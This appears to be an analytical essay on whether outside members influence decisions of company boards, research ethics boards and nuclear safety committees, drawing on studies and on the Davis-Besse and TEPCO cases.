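An outside director's early departure can warn people outside the company. *Jumping off the Sinking Ship*, an article from CEIBS, a Shanghai business school, describes research on independent directors who left Chinese companies early. Company performance tended to worsen after they left, but not after directors left at the end of the normal six years. Members of technology companies' ethics boards have also resigned in protest.

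### Could a stricter board know less?

If appointment and friendship make directors too gentle, the obvious remedy is to appoint tougher ones. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, explain how this could backfire:

1. The board both advises the chief executive and monitors him, and it needs his information to do either job well.
2. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice. But he also gives the board more reason and ability to interfere.
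3. An independent board monitors more intensively, so he risks more by being open with it.
4. If the board is tough enough, he stops sharing information. Shareholders may then be better off with a friendlier board that he is willing to inform.

A simplified version with invented numbers makes the trade-off easier to see. Let m be the probability that an informed board overrules the chief executive. Good advice is worth A to him, and being overruled costs him L. He shares his information if

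A ≥ mL

Suppose a chief executive gains 2 from the board's advice and loses 5 if the board overrules him. He shares his information with the board as long as the probability of being overruled, m, is no higher than 0.4. If shareholders gain 3 from the advice and 4 when the board overrules him, an informed board is worth 3 + 4m to them on average, and an uninformed one is worth nothing.

The last column below changes one assumption, so that a board has an 80% chance of finding out what it needs by itself when the chief executive withholds information.

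| Chance of overruling, m | Does the chief executive share? | Value if the board depends on him | Value if the board has other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.4 | Yes | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | No | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | No | 0 | 5.6 |

When the board depends on the chief executive for information, shareholders do best with a moderately tough board, and do very badly if it becomes slightly tougher. When directors have good information of their own, the toughest board is best. With these numbers, that is true whenever they can find out for themselves at least about two thirds of the time, for example by speaking to staff, commissioning an outside audit or drawing on industry contacts. Zhang, Liu and Zhong (2024), in *Network Centrality and Dissent Voting by Directors on Boards*, likewise argue that directors' effectiveness as monitors depends on whether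 they can get the information they need, as well as on their wish for a good reputation.

The argument for a friendly board also fails if the chief executive does not want the board's advice. He will then confide only in a board that never overrules him, and such a board does nothing useful with what it learns. A committee that mainly checks management therefore gains little from being friendly, though one that helps plan strategy may gain a lot. Assigning advice and monitoring to separate bodies could ease the conflict between the two jobs, provided the advisers don't pass everything they learn to the monitors.

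The evidence for the model is mixed. The model fits Duchin and colleagues' finding that outsiders helped only where information was easy to get, but those estimates are unreliable. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach point out that in the model, boards choose between projects and sometimes impose their own choice, which the Israeli boards hardly ever did. A chief executive who expects the board's approval 99% of the time on business matters has little reason to worry about being overruled, though he may still worry about losing his job.

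One of the Israeli chief executives did behave much as the model predicts. He was good at launching projects and raising money but poor at running the company day to day. The operating figures he regularly gave the board became so bad that he stopped reporting them. Because the directors were used to receiving these figures, their absence was itself a warning. It took the directors many months to conclude that he was the wrong person for the job and tell him so, and he found a post elsewhere.

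## Do lay and unaffiliated members change what research ethics boards approve?

A lay member of a research ethics board can receive every document and still not understand the science. Most outside company directors understand business, though they may struggle to find out what the company is doing.

In the United States these boards are called institutional review boards, or IRBs. Before researchers at a hospital or university can test a drug on volunteers, an IRB has to approve their plan, known as a protocol. The board weighs the risks to participants against the likely benefits, considers how the researchers will choose participants and protect their privacy, and reads the consent form. It can approve the protocol, require changes, postpone the decision ("table" it) or reject it. An outside member who persuades the board can therefore delay, alter or stop a study.

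### Two kinds of outsider

Federal regulations require research ethics boards to have at least five members, including one scientist, one nonscientist and one person who is not affiliated with the institution (Ohio State University, 2021). The unaffiliated member's immediate family cannot have ties to the institution either, according to Texas A&M University's checklist for boards, *HRP 304 WORKSHEET IRB Composition* (2024).

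The nonscientist and the unaffiliated member need not have much in common, as these invented examples show.

| Board member | Reads the protocol as a layperson? | Independent of the institution? |
|---|---|---|
| Physician on the hospital's staff | No | No |
| The hospital's own lawyer | Yes | No |
| Retired scientist from elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Local schoolteacher | Yes | Yes |

Only the last two are external members in the sense used so far. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, decided that one person may fill both seats, and many boards call anyone in either seat a "community member". Klitzman (2012), in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, argues that the NIH's decision may defeat the purpose of the regulations. He also criticizes most earlier studies for combining the two groups, which makes it hard to tell whether any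 effect comes from being a layperson or from being independent.

A research ethics board must have a nonscientist present for a meeting to be valid, but not an unaffiliated member, according to Relias Media's *IRBs improve recruitment of community members*. A board whose nonscientist is an employee of the institution can therefore approve a study with no outsider present.

Outsiders have little voting power even when they attend. In some surveys, the average board had 15 members or more. A lone outsider on a board of 15 casts the deciding vote only if the other members split 7–7. In 2003 the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, proposed reserving at least a quarter of the seats for unaffiliated members. On a board of 15, that would mean at least four outsiders, who could overturn a 7–4 majority of insiders by voting together. The legal minimum is still one, so most outsiders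 have to rely on persuading other members.

### What recordings of meetings show

For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012), Lidz, Simon and colleagues recorded 17 board meetings that community members attended at large US medical research centres. They coded the transcripts by speaker and subject. They also interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff.

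Boards usually assign each application to one or more reviewers, who study it in advance and lead the discussion. Community members were rarely the primary reviewer and said in interviews that they were hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in the same position. They were more likely than other reviewers to discuss confidentiality.

Community members played a much larger role in discussing applications that the board had not assigned to them, where they concentrated on the information in the consent form. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members mainly offered a nonscientific view of the protocol and the form, and did not seem to represent the community as much.

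That greater role may not amount to much, because members who are not reviewing an application seldom say anything. *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) studied meetings at eight of the 25 US academic medical centres with the most NIH funding. Chairs and primary reviewers made substantial contributions, and other members made few. Candilis and colleagues suggested that smaller boards might do the same work equally well. Cutting a board from 15 members to the legal minimum of five, while keeping one outsider, would also raise the outsider's share of the votes from 7% to 20%.

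The same research team recorded 20 meetings, two at each of ten centres, so three meetings apparently went ahead without a community member. According to a UMass Medical School poster on the project, boards focused mostly on reducing risks and on the quality of the research, and less than expected on the wording of consent forms. Community members were therefore most active on consent forms, which took up relatively little of the boards' time.

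These findings describe who talked, but they don't establish whether the boards would have decided differently without their community members.

*Do Community Members Have an Effective Voice in the Ethical Deliberation* (Barton, Thominet and colleagues, 2018) came closer to measuring influence. It used methods from linguistics to analyse how a board for behavioural research reached its conclusions. Community members had an effective voice when the board was deciding whether a particular protocol complied with the rules, but not when they tried to speak for their African-American community, for example by urging the board to give more thought to minority research sites and participants.

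Researchers can fix a compliance problem in one protocol with a few edits, whereas recruiting at different sites takes money and new contacts. Outsiders may have succeeded where insiders had little reason to resist, though one board is too few to be confident of this. Similarly, the Israeli company boards made small changes to proposals and hardly ever rejected one.

### What members and chairs report

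Sengupta and Lo (2003), in *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members*, surveyed 32 lay members of 11 boards at leading academic medical centres. According to Klitzman's summary, 88% had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists on the board, and 78% wanted more education for the role. Yet 72% already had advanced degrees. Respondents had served for an average of 8.4 years, so the survey probably missed many people who felt out of place and left early.

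Nonscientists on the NIH's own boards reported a more positive experience. Allison, Abbott and Wichman (2008), in *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, sent surveys to 28 nonscientists and 135 scientists, and about 25 and 84 of them replied. Nearly three quarters of the nonscientists thought reviewing the consent form was their main duty. According to a later review, *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, they also reported that they contributed actively and that other members listened to them. Some were affiliated with the NIH, which might explain why they felt more at ease and makes the survey weaker evidence about outsiders.

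Between 2007 and 2009, Klitzman interviewed 46 people, mostly chairs and administrators who ran the boards, along with some members. They came from 34 institutions, chosen from a list of the 240 with the most NIH funding. Practices varied widely. Some boards had community members read only the consent form, as a formality. One chair preferred not to make a scientist the primary reviewer, so a community member sometimes did that job.

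Another chair gave probably the clearest account of influence in these studies. That chair's board gave extra weight to community members' opinions when choosing between a minor revision and tabling the protocol. "If the consent form isn't clear, it'll get tabled," the chair told Klitzman. Tabling delays a study, so a lay member's objection on that board could change the timing of the decision as well as the wording of the form. But Klitzman relied on the chair's description of the board and did not watch meetings or check records.

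*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) gathered 38 studies from around the world and found that lay members mostly concentrated on the consent form and relied heavily on the scientists' opinions about the rest. In *A blank check or a global public good* (2022), community members in Colombia said they commented only on the consent form and did not join the discussion of the protocol. One explained that she read only the consent form because she didn't belong to the health field.

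Of the 38 studies that Tumilty and colleagues found, 19 were surveys and 13 were interview studies. Research on lay members is therefore mostly about people's opinions of boards, and very little of it examines what the boards approved.

Lay members may defer to scientists because they lack confidence, because the chair ignores them, or because they have come to trust their colleagues. Relias Media's *Nurture input from community members* quotes a chair named Gordon, who said that chairs tend to focus on the loudest people while the community member sits quietly. He recommended giving community members time to ask questions and understand the answers. That might help members who lack confidence or are ignored, but it could also lead members to defer more out of trust.

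A former community member named Slaven, quoted in the 2025 paper *(Epistemic) Injustice and Resistance in Canadian Research Ethics Governance*, said she asked fewer basic questions as she learned the jargon and grew more comfortable. She began to identify with the professionals, whom she saw as intelligent and well-intentioned, and wondered who she was to question them. She thought she might have lost her "outsider's perspective".

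Hansen and McMahon found the opposite at the Bank of England, where outsiders voted like insiders in their first year and diverged later. The difference may lie in what the outsiders brought. An economist who has settled in still has a view about interest rates and can express it with more confidence. A lay member helps partly by noticing where the form is confusing, and becomes less able to do so as they learn the vocabulary. If so, long terms suit expert outsiders better than lay ones, and the training that most of Sengupta and Lo's members wanted could make them bolder but less typical of the patients who will read the form.

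### Whom do they represent?

Under the regulations, boards should be sensitive to "community attitudes", but the nonscientist and the unaffiliated member have no stated duty to represent anyone. Even so, in the NIH survey, two thirds of the nonscientists and more than three quarters of the scientists on the boards agreed that nonscientists represent community views.

The way boards recruit and train lay and unaffiliated members makes it doubtful that these members change what gets approved. Nicholls, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross Sectional Survey of Recruitment Practices, Supports, and Perceived Roles*, analysed 76 responses from people who knew how their institution chose board members. The most common method was a referral from a current member. Almost half of respondents reported trouble finding unaffiliated members, and over 75% said unaffiliated and nonscientist members received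 no training beyond what everyone else received.

The resulting members may not seem like ordinary members of the public. One of Klitzman's interviewees described a malpractice attorney and a retired research director who contributed a lot but were not what people think of as community members. At another institution, a woman had run the IRB's office and chaired the board. She then stayed on as a community member while managing the office of a small research company whose protocols the board reviewed.

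Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, gives a more reassuring example. He had been a research scientist for more than 50 years and had sat on IRBs for 25 of them. He joined the board of Ochsner, a health system where he had once been based, after talking to his own physician, who headed the board. Butcher could question a protocol on immunology or gene therapy in a way few laypeople could. But he couldn't read a consent form as someone who had never seen one, and he had no obvious claim to speak for the local public.

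One or two people would not be representative of a community even if they were selected fairly. Suppose one in ten people in a community has a serious objection to a certain kind of study. The chance that at least one randomly chosen volunteer shares that objection is 10% with one volunteer, 19% with two, and 57% with eight. Friends of current board members are probably less likely than random volunteers to share the objection, because people who distrust the hospital are unlikely to be friends with members of its ethics board.

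Lynch, Anderson and Johnson (2023) argue in *Inclusive, engaged, and accountable institutional review boards* that boards should include diverse perspectives, but also consult the relevant communities and answer to the public. Consultation avoids the arithmetic problem because a board can ask many more people than it can seat. The people it consults may also feel more confident than nonscientist members do. Tumilty and colleagues describe a study comparing nonscientist board members with members of community advisory boards, which researchers set up to hear from the people they study. The nonscientists felt they lacked expertise, while the advisers saw themselves as experts on their own community.

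The alternative is to expect unaffiliated members to be independent of the institution, rather than to represent the public. A hospital gains money and prestige from research, and its employees may be reluctant to obstruct a colleague's grant. Someone with no job there has less to lose by objecting. On this view, Butcher is suitable because the hospital can't damage his career and he is prepared to object. It doesn't matter that he is an unusual member of the public, and his expertise is a bonus. Recruitment through friends is still a problem, because social ties can discourage objections even when no salary is at stake, as they did among company directors.

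The sociologist William Rothstein thinks boards worry too much about unaffiliated members. In Relias Media's *Nurses can add ethical focus to IRB deliberations*, he suggests adding more nurses, based on a survey in which he and a colleague asked nurses, physicians and unaffiliated members which ethical issues mattered to them. Klitzman reports that the unaffiliated members in that survey were less likely to list confidentiality as very important. Yet Lidz and colleagues heard community members raise confidentiality more often than other reviewers did. People's stated priorities may be a poor guide to what they notice in an application. More nurses also would not make a board more independent, because a nurse employed by the hospital can care about patients and still depend on the hospital for a living.

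### Does a better consent form count as a changed decision?

A change to the consent form counts as a changed decision on the definition used so far, because the board approves the form as part of the protocol, and changing it changes the terms of approval. So if lay members mostly improve consent forms, they still change decisions, although sceptics could say that they refine what the scientists have already decided. Clearer forms can also matter to participants, since someone who understands the risks may refuse to take part.

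A clearer consent form has a more limited effect on safety. Suppose a study needs 200 volunteers, each with a 1% chance of serious injury, so the researchers should expect two injuries. If a clearer form leads 50 people to refuse and the researchers recruit 50 others, they should still expect two injuries, though the injured volunteers will have better understood what they were agreeing to. If the board instead required a procedure with half the risk, the expected number would fall to one. A clearer form could reduce injuries only if so many people refused that the researchers had to shrink, redesign or abandon the study.

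It is harder to decide who deserves the credit. Informed consent is one of the criteria that federal rules require boards to consider, according to Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, so the scientists are supposed to check the consent form whether or not a lay member is there. The lay member deserves credit only for catching problems that the scientists would have missed.

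Doctors probably do miss problems in consent forms that a layperson would notice. One board chair told Klitzman that doctors find the forms straightforward because they know what all the words mean, and struggle to imagine reading one with a sixth-grade education. Klitzman's interviewees recommended schoolteachers for reviewing the forms, but a receptionist or groundskeeper on the hospital's payroll could also point out that a sentence makes no sense. Better consent forms are therefore much stronger evidence for including nonscientists on the board than for including outsiders.

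An outsider's independence would matter more when the board decides whether a profitable or prestigious study is too dangerous to run, but there is little evidence on how outsiders affect those decisions. In a 2024 British survey, *Views of research ethics committee members on end-of-participation communications for trial participants*, lay members seemed more cautious than chairs about a proposed way of communicating with people who leave a trial. The sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

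The University of Utah has gone furthest in giving laypeople votes. Only two of the ten members of its Panel C are scientists, and the rest have ties to groups that research often leaves out, such as refugees and prisoners. *University of Utah IRB*, an article by AAHRPP, which accredits research ethics boards, discusses a case where scientists were unsure how to describe a study that involved a potentially risky operation on healthy people. They asked to present it to Panel C and changed the consent language after its review. The article reports no change to the operation.

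Panel C's overwhelming lay majority can outvote its scientists, but only on the studies that reach the panel. Scientists and IRB staff help decide which ones do by identifying those that suit community review. However, panel members also advise researchers before they submit proposals, when the design is easier to change. If their advice leads researchers to drop a risky procedure, the board's records will show an uncontroversial approval.

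Utah could also use Panel C as an experiment by sending the same protocols to it and to an ordinary panel, then comparing what each approved. The University of California, Irvine did something similar with applications for research grants, which are a different kind of decision. A panel of scientists and community reviewers discussed the same four proposals as a panel of only scientists. *Exploring the potential role of community engagement* reports that community reviewers' ratings differed slightly from the scientists', but the differences had at most a minor influence on which proposals advanced. The 19 community reviewers who answered a survey afterwards rated their satisfaction at 87 out of 100. Wanting to influence which topics got funding was among their weakest reasons for taking part.

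## What have outside experts achieved on nuclear operators' safety committees?

The evidence about nuclear safety committees comes from case histories, inspection findings and rules, not statistics, because serious accidents are rare and, where every operator must have a committee, researchers have no operators without one for comparison. Case histories also overrepresent failures, because investigators write long reports about committees that missed a danger, while a committee that catches one early may record it only briefly in its minutes.

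These cases have an advantage over most studies of company directors because, after a serious failure, investigators can compare what a committee heard with what the staff knew at the time.

### The American review committee

US operators' licences have traditionally required an off-site review committee, often called a nuclear safety review board. "Off-site" means that the committee is separate from the plant's day-to-day management. Members typically include managers from elsewhere in the company and outside consultants, many of them retired regulators or executives from other operators. The committee reviews proposed changes to the plant and its licence, violations, serious equipment failures and audit results, and reports to the senior executives responsible for the company's reactors.

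The committee is advisory, so the operator's executives can keep a reactor running against its advice. Its outside members have to persuade the executives, and their most useful contribution can be knowledge of what has gone wrong at other plants.

### Davis-Besse

The reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio uses boric acid in its cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks, it turns to steam and leaves behind the acid, which can eat through ordinary steel.

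On 5 March 2002 the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), discovered a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant had leaked through a crack in one of the nozzles, the metal tubes that connect the control rod machinery to the vessel. The US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sent a task force to find out why nobody had prevented it. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes how acid had eaten through 6.63 inches of carbon steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining that was not designed to hold in the coolant. The operator's technical report, *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (Bergendahl, 2002), put the remaining metal at about 0.3 inches thick on average. The US Congress's investigative office, GAO (2004), called this the most serious safety issue at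 a commercial American nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

The leak had left clues for years, and the staff had an explanation for most of them.

| Clue | What happened | How staff explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Air coolers in the reactor building | Staff cleaned off boric acid 17 times from November 1998 to May 1999 and 11 more times by February 2002 | Mainly a change to the pipework on some relief valves |
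| Radiation monitor filters | Staff went from replacing them monthly to replacing them as often as daily; rust appeared on them in May 1999 | Inspection powder, or corrosion of other equipment |
| Coolant leakage | It rose from under 0.1 gallons a minute to 0.8, then stayed at 0.1 to 0.3 after a repair in May 1999 | The relief valves at first; afterwards, no identified source |
| Acid deposits on the lid | Inspections found them at the refuelling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000 | Leaking joints above the lid |

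### What the review board heard

A timeline in FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002) records one briefing of the company's nuclear review board. Staff had blamed Magnaflux, a brand of iron-based powder that inspectors use to find cracks in metal, for the rust on the filters. In July 1999 the board heard that the time between cleanings would increase because the level of Magnaflux was falling. Four months later, an independent laboratory reported that the particles had probably come from a steam leak.

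If the forecast was about the air coolers, it came true. Staff had cleaned them 17 times in about six months, but cleaned them only 11 times in the next 33 months. This drop may have made the harmless explanation look right, although the operator had also reversed the change to the relief valve pipework in May 1999.

In 2001 the board noted that an active leak of reactor coolant was fouling the coolers, but the NRC task force pointed out that the plant's staff already knew this. The remark had no effect by Dahl's definition of power, since the staff would have believed the same thing and kept the reactor running without it. The board could usefully have gone on to ask where the leak was and what the acid in the coolant was doing to the steel around it.

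The task force criticised several outside reviews for noting the plant's history of leaks without putting the symptoms together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer initially puts the chance of a leak onto the lid at 2%, and that each of the four clues is three times as likely with such a leak as without one. A single clue raises the chance to about 6%, but all four together raise it to 62%. The true figure would be lower, because a leak somewhere else could cause several of the clues at once. Staff who treat each clue as a separate maintenance job will miss how strong the combined evidence is, but a board that looks at the whole plant could notice if someone shows it all the clues.

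### Why the board did not stop the reactor

The board had no power to order a shutdown, and in 1999 it had a reassuring explanation from management. It also tended to be absent during refuelling shutdowns, when staff inspect and clean the lid and the best evidence is visible. At a public meeting in August 2002, FENOC's chief operating officer, Lew Myers, said the company did not usually bring the board in to examine programmes such as the boric acid inspections, because the plant was "too busy with outage" (transcript in NRC, 2002). Myers thought few other operators did any better.

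Reviewers who worked on site also fell short. The plant's quality auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the lid in 2000, but they had read the paperwork without looking at the lid or the videotapes of it. Around the same time, managers asked the in-house Independent Safety Engineering Group whether they could put off cutting access openings that would make the lid easier to inspect. The group's engineers seemed uneasy and asked whether the work could happen sooner, but agreed to the delay.

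According to Bergendahl, all but two plants with this reactor design had those openings by 1994, and in 1995 a Davis-Besse manager was still unsure they were worth $250,000. An outside expert could have told the company that other plants had already done the work, but its own staff had written this down, and they needed someone to insist that the company do it too.

Outside knowledge might have helped more with the danger from the acid. In 1993 the owners of reactors of this design estimated that a leaking nozzle could dissolve about 1.07 cubic inches of steel a year, and concluded that a leak would not threaten safe operation for at least six years. The cavity at Davis-Besse had a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches. If its sides were roughly vertical, its volume was 130 to 200 cubic inches, or 20 to 30 times the estimated loss over six years. Tests had already shown that acid solutions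 from a leaking nozzle could eat away about four inches of steel a year, but the NRC task force found that few of the regulator's staff knew about them. A board member who knew about the tests could have challenged the owners' estimate.

The regulator did not catch the problem either, which suggests that tougher or more independent outsiders might not have. NRC employees did not depend on FENOC for their careers, had an office at the plant and could have shut it down. The local inspectors and their supervisor discussed the symptoms for about three years. In 2000 the senior inspector at the plant learned of the deposits on the lid but did not tell his supervisor or follow them up. The regional office regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and was more worried about other plants.

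NRC's power did make a difference once it asked for something specific. After another plant found serious nozzle cracks in 2001, NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FENOC wanted to wait for its scheduled refuelling in the spring. NRC began preparing an order to shut the plant down, and the two sides agreed that it would shut down on 16 February 2002 for a full examination of every nozzle. During the repairs that followed, a nozzle tipped sideways, and staff investigating why found the cavity. Neither side had been looking for one, but the threat of an order had brought forward the inspection that led to its discovery.

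The review board could not make such a threat, and the executives it advised had reasons to keep the plant running. FENOC's investigators blamed management for focusing on production and doing only the minimum needed to satisfy the regulator. They also found that bonuses for senior staff rewarded production more than safety.

### Outsiders and the restart

FENOC tried to give outsiders more influence after the discovery. It asked Darrell Eisenhut, a consultant, to assess the review board, and Myers suggested bringing members in during refuelling shutdowns to check how well programmes worked in practice. FENOC's *Davis-Besse Management and Human Performance Improvement Plan* (2002) promised improvements to the board but did not specify them.

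The company also created a restart panel of industry experts and a local community member. Myers told NRC that the company would not recommend restarting the reactor until the panel was comfortable. That gave an advisory panel something close to a veto, though FENOC had granted it voluntarily and could presumably have taken it back.

Outside consultants were also frank about the company. Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) drew on 88 interviews and a survey of 661 employees. It concluded that five basic features of a good safety culture, such as clear responsibility for safety, were "not yet clearly evident" at the plant. FENOC had commissioned the evaluation as part of its plan to restart the plant, and it had little to gain from flattery because NRC would check the results.

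A smaller episode shows how an outsider with power can win an argument. Before deciding whether the plant was ready to restart, FENOC's managers rated its safety culture on dozens of points. When inspectors asked how they combined the ratings, the company produced a method based on simple averages. The inspectors objected that averaging could hide a serious safety problem among minor ones and lead to a wrong recommendation, and FENOC replaced the averages with a qualitative review. In its report on this work, two years after the reactor was shut down, the NRC still refused to sign off on the company's management reforms because some groups of employees had answered a recent survey more negatively than before (NRC 2004).

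FENOC's panel, consultants and review board all worked while the NRC controlled the restart, so the case can't show how much attention the company would have paid them without that control.

### Britain's licence condition 13

British law also keeps the operator's safety committee advisory, but it involves the regulator whenever management wants to ignore the committee's advice. The rules are in condition 13 of the standard nuclear site licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives the full text in its March 2026 guide for inspectors. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of what each rule is good for.

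| Rule | What it makes harder |
|---|---|
| The committee has at least seven members, one or more of them independent. Five must attend each meeting, including an independent member. | Meeting without an outsider |
| ONR approves the committee's terms of reference and can have any member removed. | Narrowing the committee's job or filling it with unsuitable people |
| The operator must refer certain matters to the committee, and ONR can add others. | Keeping awkward decisions off the agenda |
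| The committee may advise only at a properly constituted meeting, except in urgent cases under arrangements that ONR has approved. | Collecting members' agreement one at a time |
| ONR gets a full record of each meeting within 14 days. | Losing or softening the advice afterwards |
| If the operator intends to reject any advice, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give reasons. | Quietly ignoring the committee |

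ONR expects operators to refer their safety cases (the documented arguments that a plant is safe) and the plant modifications that matter most for safety to these committees. This addresses the problem that Australia's central bank board had in the pandemic, when executives did not consult it about important decisions. The rule may not catch a decision to do nothing, however. A manager who proposed cutting openings around a reactor lid would have to write a paper for the committee, but one who kept postponing the work might never have to. ONR does encourage committees to look beyond individual submissions, at matters such as staffing, safety culture and accidents elsewhere.

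Only one of the seven members has to be independent, so the rules do not rely on outsiders winning votes. ONR does not want operators to require the committee to agree to, endorse or approve anything, because that could undermine the committee's advisory role. The committee can still advise that a safety submission is inadequate and recommend rejecting it. Because it gives no formal approval, executives also can't later defend a bad decision by saying that the independent experts approved it.

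ONR does not count members as independent if they receive any benefit from the operator beyond the committee fee. That excludes employees, directors, contractors and consultants. Staff from a firm that works for the operator may qualify if the firm keeps them separate from that work. The operator's retired staff can also join, as long as a retiree is not the only independent member. ONR's guide sets no waiting period for former executives, unlike the draft European rules for bank directors. ONR also asks operators to choose internal members who feel able to challenge management despite depending on it for their jobs.

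The duty to report rejected advice is a comply-or-explain rule. It should lead the company to change proposals in anticipation of the committee's objections, because that will often be easier than explaining to the regulator why it is overruling its own safety experts. ONR also learns of the disagreement before the company rejects the advice, so it may have time to intervene.

But the rule covers only "advice", which the guide defines as a point that could have a significant adverse effect on nuclear safety, or put the operator in breach of its licence, if nobody acts on it. The operator need not notify ONR when it rejects anything less serious. This high threshold keeps minor disagreements from overwhelming the regulator, but it also gives some power to the people who write the minutes. If a committee softens a warning into an observation, management can reject it without notifying ONR,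 although the observation should still appear in the record that ONR receives.

A comply-or-explain rule would probably not have caught the review board's 2001 remark at Davis-Besse. As far as the task force's description shows, the board identified a leak but recommended nothing, so management had nothing to reject. A British operator would have had to send the regulator a record of the discussion within 14 days, but the American regulator already knew about the leak and did not act. The rule works only if members turn their worries into specific advice and the regulator reads it skeptically.

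Counting rejections would measure the British committees' influence no better than counting dissents does elsewhere. ONR warns its inspectors that an operator's compliance with condition 13 doesn't necessarily mean its committee is effective, and suggests sampling minutes and sitting in on meetings. Inspectors could also compare early drafts of safety submissions with the final versions.

### The American industry asks for less

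While Britain relies on the licence to give its committees force, the American industry has wanted to take them out of the licence. In 2016 its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposed a "streamlined" approach to off-site review in *EB 16-23*, whose summary describes three phases. Operators would first remove the formal licensing requirement for the committee, then use the next two phases to scale it down or up to whatever they needed to meet the standards of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body.

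The proposal suggests that operators thought the committees cost more than they were worth. It was one of a series of "efficiency bulletins", and companies that relied heavily on a committee's advice would have less reason to seek permission to shrink it. But the bulletin also said that external oversight should give an accurate picture of how a plant is performing, and that operators could target the committee's work better without the formal requirement. A committee that spends its meetings on paperwork the licence demands may have little time to walk around the plant, and Davis-Besse's board missed the cavity even though it met routinely under the old system.

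But the proposal would weaken the outsiders' position in a disagreement. A regulator can punish an operator that neglects a licence requirement. INPO also puts pressure on operators, but its members are the companies it oversees. The most informative evidence would be what operators did once they were free to choose. If they kept experienced outsiders and gave them more time at the plant, that would suggest they valued the advice. If they kept only what INPO required, the committees had probably existed mostly to satisfy the rules.

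### TEPCO after Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. In September 2012 it set up a Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee to advise its board. The chair was Dale Klein, a former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the deputy chair was Barbara Judge, a former head of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Eco-Business' *TEPCO’s nuclear reform monitoring committee launched* lists the other three members as the businessman Kenichi Ohmae, the former prosecutor Masafumi Sakurai and TEPCO's own chairman, Kazuhiko Shimokobe. Outsiders held four of the five seats, but TEPCO did not have to follow their advice.

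On 12 October 2012, the day of the committee's first meeting, TEPCO acknowledged for the first time that it could have avoided the disaster (The Christian Science Monitor, *Why Tokyo Electric Power didn't act on safety issues before tsunami*, 2012). Two months later, Klein said that the company had not taken responsibility at first, "and that has now changed" (Claims Journal, 2012). He also said that the committee had struggled to get accurate and transparent information, and that TEPCO still underestimated how hard it would be to transform itself.

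The committee can't have persuaded TEPCO to make the admission at a meeting held the same day. Members may have pressed for it beforehand, or managers may have expected a panel of foreign regulators and a former prosecutor to reject the company's earlier account. But Sakurai had already served on the Japanese parliament's investigation of the accident, so TEPCO was under pressure to change its account before the committee existed. The company also needed to restore confidence if it wanted to run its other big plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

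Over the following year the outsiders criticised TEPCO in public. In August 2013, while contaminated water was leaking from storage tanks at Fukushima, Klein told the company to speed up its reforms and criticised its "lack of an effective communication programme", according to *Committee Criticises Tepco On Safety Reforms And Communications* (Dalton, 2013). He did not have to resign to make these criticisms public.

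Eco-Business' *Tepco advisers urge separate entity to decommission plant* reports that the committee's advisers also wanted a separate organisation to take over the clean-up. Klein suggested following the owner of Three Mile Island, which formed an independent unit after its accident, and Judge mentioned a government-funded body as an alternative. In April 2014 TEPCO created a dedicated decommissioning company but kept it as a division within TEPCO, which resembles Klein's suggestion more than Judge's. It is uncertain how much credit the advisers deserve, because Japan's nuclear regulator had just classed one of the leaks as the worst accident since the meltdowns, and TEPCO had to show that it was acting.

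Most of the committee's other recommendations were too broad to tell whether TEPCO adopted them. In December 2014 it called for a safety culture that reached from senior management to supervisors in the field, according to *External Monitoring Committee Finalizes Proposals on TEPCO’s Nuclear Reform* (2014) by JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association. The committee later reviewed TEPCO's self-assessment and found that the company had made significant advances, according to World Nuclear News' *Advisory committee reports on Tepco's self-assessment*. Yet in January 2019, more than five years after Klein's public complaint, the committee was still proposing that TEPCO strengthen communication, along with governance, training, safety culture and internal oversight, according to JAIF. At its next meeting, the committee checked what TEPCO had done about these proposals, which many advisory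 bodies don't do.

TEPCO also found the outsiders useful for its reputation. In July 2014 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the lessons of Fukushima for American plants. TEPCO (2014) claimed in a press release that the report largely embraced reforms the company was already making, and it quoted both Klein and Judge. Klein said "we are applying many lessons learned at TEPCO's nuclear facilities". The wording may mean little, but a monitor who says "we" may have begun to identify with the company, much as the lay member of the Canadian ethics board came to identify with the scientists.

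The committee's job may have encouraged this, since TEPCO's *Nuclear Reform* page says that it "monitors and supports" the company's reforms. Members who help to shape a programme have a stake in its success and may find it harder to report that it is failing. But helping also let them see plans early. At its second meeting, the committee received an interim report, TEPCO's *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012), which has a section on the views the two sides had exchanged. Comparing it with the final plan would be one way to look for changes that the outsiders caused.

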